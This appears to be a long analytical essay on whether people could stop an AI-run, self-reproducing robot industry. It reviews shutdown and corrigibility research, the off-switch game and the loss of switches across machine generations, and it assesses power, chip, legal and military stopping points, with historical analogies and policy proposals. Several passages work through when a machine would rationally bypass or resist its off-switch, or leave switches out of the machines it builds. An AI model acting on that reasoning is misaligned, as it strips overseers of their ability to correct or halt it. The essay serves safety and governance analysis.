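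The chairs who drafted the code's safety chapter reply that it concerns only about 5 to 15 companies, all of which make the most advanced models. The code also lets smaller firms do less paperwork. These points address the concern about start-ups but not the larger concern about competition. The main drawback of a real threshold is the delay when a model crosses it, and a developer that waits may lose customers to one that does not. Governments could reduce this problem by adopting the same threshold, as the Seoul ministers intended, but they have not yet agreed on one.

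### Factories and robots that reproduce

None of these texts covers factories or robots that build more of their own kind. The EU lists come closest. Recital 110 mentions a model's capacity to control physical systems, and the code names it as a possible source of risk. Both list self-replication as a separate item, and neither covers the combination. The code's safety chapter also applies only to developers of AI models, not to those who build other products with them, although developers should consider how others are likely to use their models.

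A hypothetical company runs mines, chip plants and robot factories with almost no staff. It doubles its number of robots every year, and its directors approve every new site. The company would not meet the Seoul description, because no AI model copies itself to another computer and people authorise all of the growth. The American order would have required it to report only if it trained a very large model or owned a large computing cluster. In the EU, the developer of the AI model would have duties, but the company that owned the factories might have none under the code.

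Ordinary laws on planning, pollution and machine safety would still apply to each site, but they would not require anyone to report how much of its own equipment the industry made, how fast it was growing or how many people it still needed. A regulator could therefore find every factory safe and still miss the point at which the industry as a whole stopped needing people. The Foresight guidelines for nanotechnology recommended keeping some essential part outside the loop, but ordinary laws would not require the owner to do this.

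One reason for the gap is that no such industry exists, whereas researchers can already watch models copy themselves. In the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003, the US Congress told the National Research Council to assess whether self-replicating nanoscale machines, among other things, needed standards or guidelines, but the act set no limits on them.

Industrial policy also works against such a rule. China's 2024 framework treats a foreign government's power to cut off chips, software and tools as a safety risk, and asks developers to secure their supply chains. Other countries are subsidising their own chip plants and mines for similar reasons. Each country that succeeds makes its industry harder for outsiders to stop. Its own government would keep control only while the industry depended on people who answered to that government.

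## Whether a machine would accept being switched off, and pass the switch on

Once an industry can do without supplies from people, stopping it depends more on whether the machines obey an order to stop. A simple machine has to obey, but an AI system that knows what its off-switch does and can disable it might keep running. In a closed production loop, the machines also build all the new machines, so new machines would have an off-switch only if the existing ones kept including it.

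### Reasons to stay running

Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous without special precautions, because "it will resist being turned off". It would resist even without a survival instinct, because it cannot win at chess while switched off. The same reasoning applies to nearly any goal that takes time to reach. Omohundro also expected such a robot to copy itself onto other machines and to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Researchers call aims like these instrumentally convergent, meaning that they help achieve many different goals.

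In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) objects that agents do not always do what would help them. Money would help him reach many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people's welfare. A machine with several goals might likewise accept shutdown.

Much depends on how heavily the machine weighs obedience against production. Suppose a machine that runs a steelworks values obedience as much as 100 tonnes of steel. It would obey an order that reduced its output by 50 tonnes but ignore one that reduced it by 5,000. A larger industry loses more output by stopping, so the weight that makes a machine obey when it runs one steelworks might be too small when it runs a thousand.

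*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out Krakovna and Kramar's attempt to show formally that most goals favour staying on. They assume that training settles an agent's goals only for situations it has met, and that in a new situation every way of assigning values to the outcomes is equally likely. If an assignment makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the value of shutdown with that of a state the agent can keep returning to gives an equally likely assignment under which a patient agent stays on. With nine such states, shutdown would be best in only about one case in ten.

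Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because modern AI systems apply what they have learned to unfamiliar cases. In his example, a system that has learned not to steal ordinary snakes will probably leave a rare white one alone too. But a system can also learn the wrong lesson. In his paper on instrumental convergence, Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys, then collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. He expects such mistakes to become rarer as training covers more situations. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that AI models usually comply with shutdown requests, but none of the seven tested complied in every scenario.

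### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for conditions under which a machine would have reason to keep its off switch. Their game is between a person and a robot that aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure what that is. The robot can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch.

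Suppose the plan is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the person always judges rightly.

| Robot's choice | If the plan is good | If the plan is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is best because the person's decision gives the robot information it lacked. If lightning triggered the switch half the time instead, the robot would learn nothing from the switch being triggered, and waiting would be worth only 1.

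People also make mistakes. If the person errs with probability e, stopping a good plan or allowing a bad one, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

Waiting is better than acting at once only if e is below 0.4. If the person is wrong half the time, waiting is worth 1, which is less than acting at once, so the robot serves that person better by bypassing the switch.

A more confident robot has less reason to tolerate mistakes. If the plan is good with probability p, and p is at least one half, acting is worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10p − 10e. Waiting is therefore better only if

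e < 1 − p.

A robot that is 99 per cent sure of its plan should defer only to someone who errs less than once in 100 times. If it is completely sure, it has no incentive to defer, because waiting is never better than acting, and is as good only if the person never errs.

Ignoring the off-switch is sometimes sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool alone and should not let the child switch it off. The same reasoning is more worrying in a chip plant, where an AI system might judge that the human operators understand the process too poorly to overrule it.

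*The Off-Switch Game* also models a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. At one setting of its formula, the person misjudges a plan worth ±10 about 12 per cent of the time and a plan worth ±1 about 45 per cent of the time. If each plan has a 0.6 chance of being good, the robot should wait for the person's decision when the stakes are high, because waiting has an expected value of 4.8 and acting 2. When the stakes are low, it should act at once, because acting is worth 0.2 and waiting 0.15. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the game to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) examines the effect of private information.

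Designers cannot solve the problem by making a robot as unsure as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want cannot choose a useful plan to propose. The loss grows with the number of plans available. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the person's decision is the only source of information in their game. If the robot could learn about people's wishes another way, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

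### Corrigibility and successors

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call a machine corrigible if it tolerates or assists its creators' attempts to change it or turn it off. They doubted that making a machine uncertain about its goals would be enough to make it corrigible. Suppose programmers tell a machine to maximise people's inner satisfaction and let it find out what satisfies them. The machine can't learn that its programmers chose the wrong measure, so it might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, then resist when people try to stop it from drugging them.

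For a machine with a shutdown button, they list five requirements:

1. It shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It does not try to prevent this.
3. It does not try to bring this about.
4. It builds other machines only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

A simple reward for shutting down is hard to set. If it is too small, the machine has reason to guard the button. If it is too large, the machine has reason to press the button itself, or to misbehave until people do. Soares and colleagues therefore examined a method, based on work by Stuart Armstrong, that makes the machine indifferent. When someone presses the button, the machine receives a correction to its score:

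correction = expected value if nobody presses − expected value of shutdown.

Shutdown is then worth the same to the machine as carrying on. But the correction gives the machine an incentive to press its own shutdown button after bad luck. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 for heads and nothing for tails. If the machine only watches, its expected value is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, its expected value is 10, because the correction then gives it the same value as heads.

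Indifference also gives the machine no reason to build obedient successors. Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a machine that starts a construction project and writes the software for all the heavy machinery. Suppose, using invented numbers, that making the machinery obey shutdown commands takes a little time, which lowers the project's value from 1,000 to 999. If the machinery keeps running after someone presses the button, the machine incurs a penalty of a million.

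| | Machinery obeys | Machinery does not obey |
|---|---|---|
| Value if nobody presses | 999 | 1,000 |
| Value of shutdown before correction | 0 | −1,000,000 |
| Correction | 999 | 1,001,000 |
| Value of shutdown after correction | 999 | 1,000 |

The correction cancels the penalty, so the machine does better without obedient machinery whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove that this holds however large the penalty is and however little the machine saves by leaving that machinery out.

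Designers could add a separate penalty for building machines without switches. Soares and colleagues think this would give the machine a reason to look for loopholes in the penalty's wording. If the penalty mentioned only new robots, a factory might remove the switches from old ones during repairs. Designers also cannot simply require obedient successors above all else, since a machine might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

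The off-switch game suggests a better answer, although it does not include successors. A robot that is unsure what is best for people has the same reason to put a switch in the machines it builds as to keep its own. In the example above, a reliable person with a switch raises the value of a plan from 2 to 6, so a switch in a successor is worth including if doing so lowers that value by less than 4. But if the builder is 99 per cent sure of the successor's plan, the switch adds at most 0.1, and nothing if the person errs more than 1 per cent of the time. A builder that became more confident with each generation would therefore have less reason each time to pass the switch on.

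People would also have to define what counts as shutting down. Soares and colleagues ask whether a machine constructing a building should release its heavy machinery at once, which could endanger people nearby. If it must first dismantle what it has built, parts of the machine would have to stay active for hours or days. A production loop would have many such jobs under way at any time.

### Thornley's shutdown problem

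*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) shows that similar difficulties affect a wider class of agents than Soares and colleagues studied. The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley uses "wants" to mean only that an agent acts as if it wanted something.

In the basic case, the agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. These choices affect only the probability of shutdown. Thornley proves that under six conditions, most of which look harmless, an agent that prefers to keep running will reliably try to prevent shutdown, and one that prefers to stop will try to cause it. If people would press the button with probability 0.5 and the agent can reduce this to 0.1, even a slight preference for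 staying on will lead it to do so.

It is hard to make a useful agent indifferent to when it shuts down, because it has to care about many other differences between outcomes. Suppose an agent discovers facts and prefers more of them to fewer. It can run for a short or a long time and discover between zero and five facts in either case, so there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. Thornley shows that if the agent can rank any two outcomes or treat them as tied, at most six of these pairs can be ties. In each of the other 30 or more, the agent prefers one run to the other, which could lead it to interfere with the shutdown button.

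Interfering with the button usually takes time or energy, but a patient agent may consider this worthwhile. Thornley proves that an agent willing to give up something now for a larger gain later will, in some cases, also give up something now to control the button later. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up. Patience would be hard to leave out of a robot industry, because building a factory means giving up output now in return for more later.

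Thornley suggests that agents might avoid the shutdown problem if they could not rank some pairs of outcomes. For example, a person may have no preference between two careers, even if one then offers slightly higher pay. If the person had valued the careers exactly equally, the extra pay would have settled the choice. An agent that similarly could not rank short runs against long ones would not prefer a long run just because it produced more. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for combining such incomplete preferences with uncertainty about what people want.

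In 2026, Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents on this principle. Thorstad's paper on the shutdown problem describes how the agents collected coins on a grid and could prolong the game by moving onto a particular square. They learned to choose short and long games about equally often and to collect nearly as many coins as each allowed. Thorstad objects that this makes them less useful. If the short game offers one coin and the long game 100, such an agent averages about 50, while an ordinary one learns to collect all 100. Factory owners would have a commercial reason to avoid that loss. The method also addresses only part of the problem in a production loop, because Thornley's definition covers an agent's own shutdown but not the shutdown of machines it builds.

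#### What a request changes

Thorstad's main reply to Thornley is that Thornley's theorem leaves out the effect of being asked to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which would like to eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. A request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would do harm. It also makes resisting an act of disobedience, which an agent that respects people's wishes has reason to avoid.

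The strength of that evidence depends on how sure the machine already is. In the off-switch example, the machine gives its plan a 60 per cent chance of being good. If a person who errs one time in ten then tells it to stop, the chance falls to

(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) ≈ 0.14,

and carrying on is worth about −7. A machine that was 99 per cent sure beforehand would still be 92 per cent sure, and carrying on would be worth about +8. It would stop only if it also cared about obeying the request itself.

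Thornley doubts that designers could be confident of giving a machine a strong and general enough dislike of tampering with the shutdown button. Nobody can yet reliably predict how AI systems will behave, and "tampering" is a complicated concept. Thorstad answers that designers would need to train this dislike only if the machine were otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe after people had urged it to stop. He accepts that AI systems will not always do what people want, but thinks this is far from showing that they would be willing to do this.

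Thorstad is right that the theorems do not show that machines will resist a clear warning of catastrophe. But people who rely on an off-switch need evidence that machines will obey it, and his reply provides none. In a production loop, they would need this evidence for each new design as well as for the machines they had tested.

### If some copies lose the switch

Even if every machine obeyed its switch, some copies might lack one. A made-up example, which comes from none of these papers, shows how the loss could spread. It starts with one machine that has a working switch. In each round, every machine builds one copy. By accident, 0.1 per cent of the copies made by machines with a switch lose it, and all their descendants lack it too. The total doubles each round, while the number of machines with a switch grows on average by a factor of 1.999. After 20 rounds, the number without a switch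 is

2²⁰ − 1.999²⁰ ≈ 1,048,576 − 1,038,140 ≈ 10,400.

If people now use the switch, 99 per cent of the machines stop. The other 10,400 keep building copies and restore the working population to its old size in just under seven rounds. By then no working machine has a switch, so a second attempt to switch them off has no effect.

The figure of 10,400 is an average, and the number would be much higher if the switch were lost early. The first copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of lacking the switch, and if it does, at least half of the final population will too.

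The error-correcting codes that engineers propose for replicators could make copying so exact that the switch would very rarely be lost by accident. If one copy in a billion lost it, the chance that any of the million machines lacked a switch would be only about 1 in 1,000.

Inspecting every new machine and destroying 99 per cent of those without a switch before they started work would cut their number after 20 rounds from 10,400 to about 10, because inspectors would also catch most copies of the machines they had missed. But the last round alone produces about 520,000 new machines. At one hour per machine, checking them would take about 290 inspectors a full year, and the next round would need twice as many inspectors. If machines did the inspecting, people would have to trust them to report missing switches.

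A switch outside the machines, such as control of their electricity, would not have to be copied into each new machine. It would work whether or not a machine had its own switch, as long as people controlled the supply and the machines had no other source of power.

Exact copying helps prevent accidental loss of the switch, but it would not stop machines from leaving the switch out deliberately. If each machine did this to save a little time, like the builder in Soares and colleagues' construction example, only the original machine would have a switch after 20 rounds. People would have to rely on inspectors who could reject the new design, or on a switch that the machines did not build.

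## Whether people could stop a self-maintaining production system, and whether they would

A switch outside the machines, such as their electricity supply, is useful only if people still control it when they need it and are willing to accept the damage that using it would cause.

### Six ways to stop an industry

The most direct way to stop a self-maintaining production system is to cut its electricity. Utilities and grid operators control most of the supply today, and governments can usually give them orders in an emergency. Disconnecting one factory harms few people apart from its workers and customers, but disconnecting a whole region also stops water pumps and refrigerators, and eventually hospitals, when their generators run out of fuel. A closed loop would run its own power stations, with no human staff to take the government's orders. People could still cut power lines or block fuel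 deliveries, but that wouldn't stop a factory with enough solar panels and batteries.

A few companies control the supply of advanced chips. TSMC makes most of them, and its most advanced lithography machines come only from the Dutch company ASML. The American, Dutch and Japanese governments already restrict some exports of chips or chip-making equipment. An embargo would work slowly, because chips already in use keep running for years. An embargo on AI chips would mainly affect data centres, while a broader one would also affect makers of cars, phones and medical equipment. Neither embargo would work once the loop had its own chip plants.

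Precision gears wear out sooner than parts that don't move, so withholding them would take effect faster. Chinese and Japanese manufacturers dominate the trade in these gears, and few people outside factories would notice a shortage for some time. A large stock of spare gears would delay the effect, and withholding gears would have no effect if the production system could make its own.

Telephone companies, cable owners and satellite operators could cut communications. That would stop robots controlled from a distant data centre, but not robots with AI models on board or factories with their own networks. Banks, emergency services and most businesses use the public networks, so shutting them all down would do great harm within hours.

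Owners can also close a factory, and courts can order them to close it, freeze their accounts or cancel their permits. A judge can limit the harm from a shutdown by allowing months for compliance and exempting food or medicine. But these orders depend on managers, bank employees and guards to carry them out. A closed production loop would have no such staff and would not need a bank account to obtain supplies, so a court order would work only if the machines obeyed it or someone enforced it.

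Armies and police can occupy or destroy factories. They might still be able to after the production loop closes, but doing so in another country could start a war. The industry could also supply weapons for its own defense. Binder expects a state with few people and an autonomous industry to have far more firepower than a much more populous state without one.

If the production loop closed, court orders and embargoes on parts would be the first means of stopping it to fail, and these do the least harm to bystanders. People would then have to rely on cutting power and communications or on military attack.

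### Why factories should be easier to stop than software

A robot industry would be harder to hide than a copied AI model, which can be hidden on a home computer, because it needs large, fixed buildings. Epoch AI estimated that factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need ten square kilometres of floor space, not counting the mines, steelworks and chip plants. Energy use is also hard to hide. If sunlight averages 200 watts per square metre and solar panels convert a fifth of it, an industry that uses one gigawatt needs 25 square kilometres of panels. Almost all of that energy ends up as heat, which satellites can detect.

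People would not have to find every robot to stop the system, because robots cannot reproduce without the plants that make their chips and gears. A government could prepare by keeping a list of these plants and limiting their number.

People could also deliberately keep one necessary production step for themselves. The best choice would be making a part that wears out quickly, is hard to copy and has no good substitute. Suppose every robot needs a joint that lasts six months, only factories with human staff make it, and owners may store no more than three months' supply. If deliveries stopped, the stock would run out within three months, and the last joints fitted would fail about six months later. The industry would stop within about nine months, without any use of force.

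People could probably stop a robot industry while it is small or still needs human work, but it is less certain that they would.

### Dependence on what the machines make

The NASA team's worry about unplugging the computers of 1980 applies here too, because people may need the industry's products. A simple calculation shows how this affects the decision. Suppose a government thinks the industry has a probability p of causing a catastrophe with a loss of L, and a shutdown would cost C. On average, stopping it is worthwhile if

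p × L > C.

If shutting down the industry would do 1 per cent as much harm as the catastrophe, the government should act when the probability of catastrophe is above 1 per cent. If the industry produces most of the country's food and medicine, a shutdown might do 30 per cent as much harm, and the government would need to think the probability was above 30 per cent. As the country grows more dependent on the industry, officials will therefore want more evidence before they act.

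People may also be unsure who or what is attacking them. In *Infinite Potential*, a series of crisis exercises run by the American research organisation RAND, participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to identify the attacker correctly, because the international response depended on it. If a government mistook another country's attack for one by AI and shut down its own factories, it would weaken itself without any benefit.

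### Binder's argument that someone would permit the robots

Binder expects regulation to slow a robot industry but not to prevent one. If one American state banned the robots, a neighbouring state would allow them and collect the profits. If the United States gave them up and China did not, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. Even if both stopped, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing the technology. A country that allowed the robots would be far richer within a few years, so the temptation would last, and Binder concludes that someone would accept.

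Military rivalry strengthens this argument. A government might accept being poorer than its neighbour but not being defenceless against it. It would also have reason to fear that a rival would use any agreed pause to catch up.

But Binder also assumes that an automated economy could be built almost anywhere, which is not yet true. A country willing to build one still needs chips, lithography machines and precision gears from the few places that make them. While that is the case, a small group of governments could prevent most others from building a closed loop. His argument applies much better to a later period, when several countries have complete supply chains of their own.

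### Gradual disempowerment

People might also lose the power to stop an industry even if no machine tries to take that power from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people because people openly influence them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people's work. Wages have accounted for about 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for around 70 per cent.

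If machines did the work, most income would no longer go to workers, who would then have less to spend. A strike would not stop production. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies, and no longer needed people as workers or soldiers, would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

Kulveit and colleagues also explain why people might not resist as automation spreads. A company that insists on close human oversight makes decisions more slowly than its competitors and may lose business to them. People stop training for jobs they expect machines to take over, so returning to human labour becomes harder. Companies that profit from automation can use some of the profits to influence politicians and public opinion.

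In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may become richer even as they lose influence over the economy, so they may see no reason to object. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs. The off-switch might still work in either case, but most people would have no say over whoever controlled it.

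Nobody has tested this argument directly, because no modern economy has run without human labour. Binder offers the closest comparison, pointing out that rulers who live on oil revenue often ignore their people. But Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, which suggests that institutions can survive if they are already strong. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Anthropic's pause in November 2026 shows that companies can interrupt it, at least for a few weeks. Kulveit and colleagues suggest ways to slow the process but say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

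### A few willing or frightened helpers

Keeping a human step in the production loop protects people only if the workers who do it would refuse to help when it mattered. In the debate with Cotra, Lee hoped that people would not put up with taking orders from an AI system through an earpiece.

The number of workers needed also matters, because a small group is cheaper to pay. If 1,000 people were enough, an AI system could offer each of them $1 million a year for a total of $1 billion. The same offer to 20 million people would cost $20 trillion. The workers might not know what they were supporting, since a mechanic who repairs a pump rarely asks who owns the factory. A production step left to humans is therefore a good safeguard only if it needs many people, or a few whom the machines cannot easily replace.

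### The Conficker worm

Past attempts to stop things that spread show how well people do in practice. Conficker, a computer worm, began infecting Windows machines in November 2008, a few weeks after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used. Each infected computer generated a list of 250 web addresses a day and tried to reach them for new instructions. Defenders had to block every address, because the worm's author needed to register only one to send those instructions.

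Software companies, researchers and the organisations that manage web addresses formed a group to do this. According to the Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review for the US Department of Homeland Security, it was probably the largest private collaboration on cybersecurity until then. Conficker's author responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day, and the defenders had less than three weeks to arrange blocks with more than 100 countries. The defenders made mistakes, and the author updated nearly a million computers, but they kept most of the network out of the author's control.

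Removing the worm was much less successful. A year after its release, it was still on 5 to 13 million computers. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found nearly a million infected machines after six years, although the attackers had abandoned them long before. In the median country, infections fell by 37 per cent a year. Several countries had national centres to help people clean their computers, but infections there fell no faster than elsewhere. Two North American internet providers told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others caught the worm again soon after removing it.

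The defenders relied heavily on volunteers, so the effort had no single budget. A $72 million fraud ring used the worm to sell fake antivirus software, but that sum doesn't measure the total damage or the cost of the clean-up.

A decline of 37 per cent a year halves the number of infections in 18 months and takes almost ten years to reduce it by 99 per cent. Removing machines at that rate could only just offset their growth if they doubled every 18 months, and Binder expects a robot economy to double faster, in about a year.

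A robot industry would be easier to find than the Conficker worm, which was spread over millions of computers whose owners mostly did not know they had it. But Conficker's attackers gave up, while an AI system running an industry might keep adapting. Conficker's clean-up was slow partly because infected computers still did what their owners wanted, so many owners had little reason to act. The same could be true of robots. When internet providers quarantined customers infected with the later Mirai botnet, most infections were gone within two weeks, which suggests that forcing owners to act works better than advising them to.

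### The New World screwworm

The New World screwworm is a fly whose larvae eat the living flesh of cattle, wildlife and sometimes people. The United States began a large campaign against it in the 1950s, using flies sterilised with radiation. Females usually mate only once, so one that mates with a sterile male leaves no offspring.

This method becomes more effective as the population shrinks. Suppose there are one million wild males, each generation would normally be five times larger than the last, and planes release nine million sterile males every generation. One mating in ten is then fertile, so the next generation has

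1,000,000 × 5 × 0.1 = 500,000

wild males. With the same number of sterile flies, only about one mating in 19 is now fertile, and the following generation has about 132,000. Two generations later, there are about 50.

The United States declared itself free of the fly in 1966, but the fly returned, causing about 95,000 cases in 1972 alone. The last American outbreak of that period ended in 1982. Mexico was free of the fly by 1991 and Panama by 2006, about half a century after the campaign began. A plant in Panama kept producing sterile flies for release along the Colombian border to prevent the fly from returning from South America.

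In 2023 the barrier failed. Cases in Panama rose from about 25 a year to more than 6,500, and by November 2024 the fly had reached Mexico. By September 2025 it was within about 110 kilometres of Texas. The US government closed the border to Mexican cattle and announced plans for its own plant to produce 300 million sterile flies a week, at a cost of up to $750 million.

The screwworm campaign shows that people can remove a self-reproducing population from most of a continent, but must keep paying for a barrier to stop it returning. People would lack two of the campaign's advantages against a robot industry. Governments and farmers all wanted screwworms gone because nobody profits from them, whereas robots would have owners and customers. Flies also could not understand the plan and learn to avoid sterile mates, but an intelligent industry might understand what people were doing and change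 its methods.

In another respect, robots should be easier to remove than flies, because a pair of robots cannot build the chip plant needed to make more robots. A single fertile pair of flies can start a new population in any warm place with animals.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best example of countries giving up a profitable industrial product together. They agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every country eventually joined the treaty. They have since cut production and use of the chemicals it originally targeted by about 99 per cent, and most CFC production had ended by 2010.

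Under the Montreal Protocol, richer countries have contributed more than $4 billion to help poorer ones change their factories, and the poorer ones had about ten extra years to comply. Members also restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that stayed outside, so refusing to join meant losing suppliers and customers. The ozone layer recovers slowly because CFCs stay in the air for decades. Scientists expect the hole over Antarctica to close in the 2060s.

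The treaty also survived serious cheating. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Scientists used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell sharply. The violation had lasted about six years before anyone reported it, even though CFC-11 can be measured in the air anywhere on Earth.

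Three differences make an agreement on robots harder than the one on CFCs. CFCs do not reproduce, so six years of cheating added a limited amount of gas, while an industry that doubled every year would have grown 64-fold in that time. Chemical companies could sell substitutes that did much the same job as CFCs, but an autonomous industry might have no equally profitable substitute. Giving up CFCs also made no country easier to invade, whereas giving up an autonomous industry could mean military inferiority.

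The first two cases show that removal takes years even when nobody defends what is being removed. The Montreal Protocol is stronger evidence for the optimistic view, but mainly for action before a loop closes, when countries still need one another's goods.

### RAND's assessment of global options

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, asked what the United States could do alone and at short notice if a dangerous AI system had spread around the world. He examined three options:

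- exploding nuclear weapons at high altitude, so that the electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics on the ground;
- shutting down the internet;
- releasing specialised AI programs to take over the rogue system's computing power or delete it.

He found that none of the three options, an electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown or specialised AI programs, was likely to be reliable. Nobody knows how much equipment a pulse would disable, and it could cripple human infrastructure or start a nuclear war. The internet has too many alternative routes to be shut down completely, and even a partial shutdown would disrupt essential services. Specialised AI programs could be more precise, but they are speculative and might themselves get out of control.

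Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools probably would not provide an effective solution, and that prevention is especially important because the countermeasures are so weak. Vermeer also concludes that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, because acting alone at the last minute is risky and probably not enough.

His analysis is preliminary and leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre. He thinks these would probably be better when authorities can identify specific targets. The pessimistic conclusion therefore applies mainly to software that has already spread, and less to a robot industry whose factories people can find. It would apply more fully to a closed loop that had sites in many countries and could repair the damage.

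### Proposals to preserve a switch

Prevention would mean keeping at least one of the less harmful stopping points. The main proposals differ in whose cooperation they need and how easily others could detect cheating.

| Proposal | Who must cooperate | How others could detect cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Retained human steps | All owners of robot factories and the workers who do the step | Surprise tests in which deliveries stop |
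| Growth caps | Governments that license factories and power stations | Satellite images, energy use, machine counts |
| Chip controls | The few countries that make advanced chips and chip-making equipment | Shipping records, chip inventories, location checks |
| International shutdown agreement | Every country able to build a closed loop | All of these, plus inspections on site |

#### Retained human steps

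A government could require every robot to contain a part that only people make. It would be hard to prove that machines could not make the part too. Inspectors could stop deliveries without warning and check that production falls on schedule. If production continued, the owner would have a hidden stock or a secret production line. The tests would reduce output somewhat, but they would show workers and officials that withholding the part could still stop production.

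Dividing the step among several countries would make it harder to bribe or threaten the people who do it. If three countries each made one essential part, any of them could stop the industry. But each could also use its part to blackmail the other two, so each would have a reason to develop its own version of the others' parts. China's efforts to secure its chip supplies are an example of this.

#### Growth caps

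A cap on growth would keep the industry small enough for people to stop and replace. Its main advantage is that inspectors could easily detect rapid cheating. Suppose the cap is 10 per cent a year and inspectors' counts of the machines can be wrong by up to 10 per cent. An owner whose industry doubled in a year would have 82 per cent more machines than allowed, so one count would be enough. An owner whose industry grew by 15 per cent a year would be only 4.5 per cent over after one year, and inspectors could not be sure of the violation until the third annual count, when the excess would be about 14 per cent.

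Governments would still have to enforce the cap against companies that provided jobs, taxes or weapons. A cap on size also does not prevent closure, since even a small industry might become able to make all its own parts. A cap would therefore work best together with a production step that requires people.

#### Chip controls

Chip controls need the fewest participants. Governments could monitor shipments, keep inventories of advanced chips and require features that reveal a chip's location. Smugglers could still move some chips, because a valuable load fits in a suitcase, but supplying millions of robots this way would be much harder.

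The controls would have to cover chip-making equipment and its spare parts as well as finished chips. Otherwise, a country could buy the machines for a complete plant and stop depending on its suppliers. The controls also give other countries a reason to build such a plant. They may therefore delay this independence while making later embargoes less effective.

#### An international shutdown agreement

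An agreement among all capable countries to stop dangerous AI systems everywhere would answer Binder's objection most directly, but would also be the hardest to negotiate. In RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, 24 US-based experts assessed 11 kinds of measure in early 2025. They were not very optimistic that most were feasible or desirable, and became more sceptical over three rounds of questions. The study suggested that comprehensive federal action in the United States was unlikely in the near term. The experts gave these views before the serious AI incidents of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

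The parties would also have to decide who could order a shutdown. If every country had to agree, any one of them could refuse in order to protect its own industry, but if one country could decide alone, it could threaten the economies of all the others. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes the present course as likely to end in catastrophe and counts both loss of control and authoritarian lock-in among the risks. Giving a single government the power to order a shutdown could reduce the risk of losing control but increase the risk of authoritarian lock-in.

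A more modest agreement could follow the Montreal Protocol. Countries could allow robot factories but ban the final step to full closure, so that every industry still needed something from people. They would keep most of the economic benefit, which would make the agreement easier to accept than a complete ban. Richer members could pay for inspections in poorer ones, and all members could refuse to trade chips and machine tools with countries that did not join.

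To catch cheating in time, inspectors would have to look for the last factories needed to close the production loop, such as a chip or gear factory that could run without staff. Trade penalties would deter a country only until it finished those factories.
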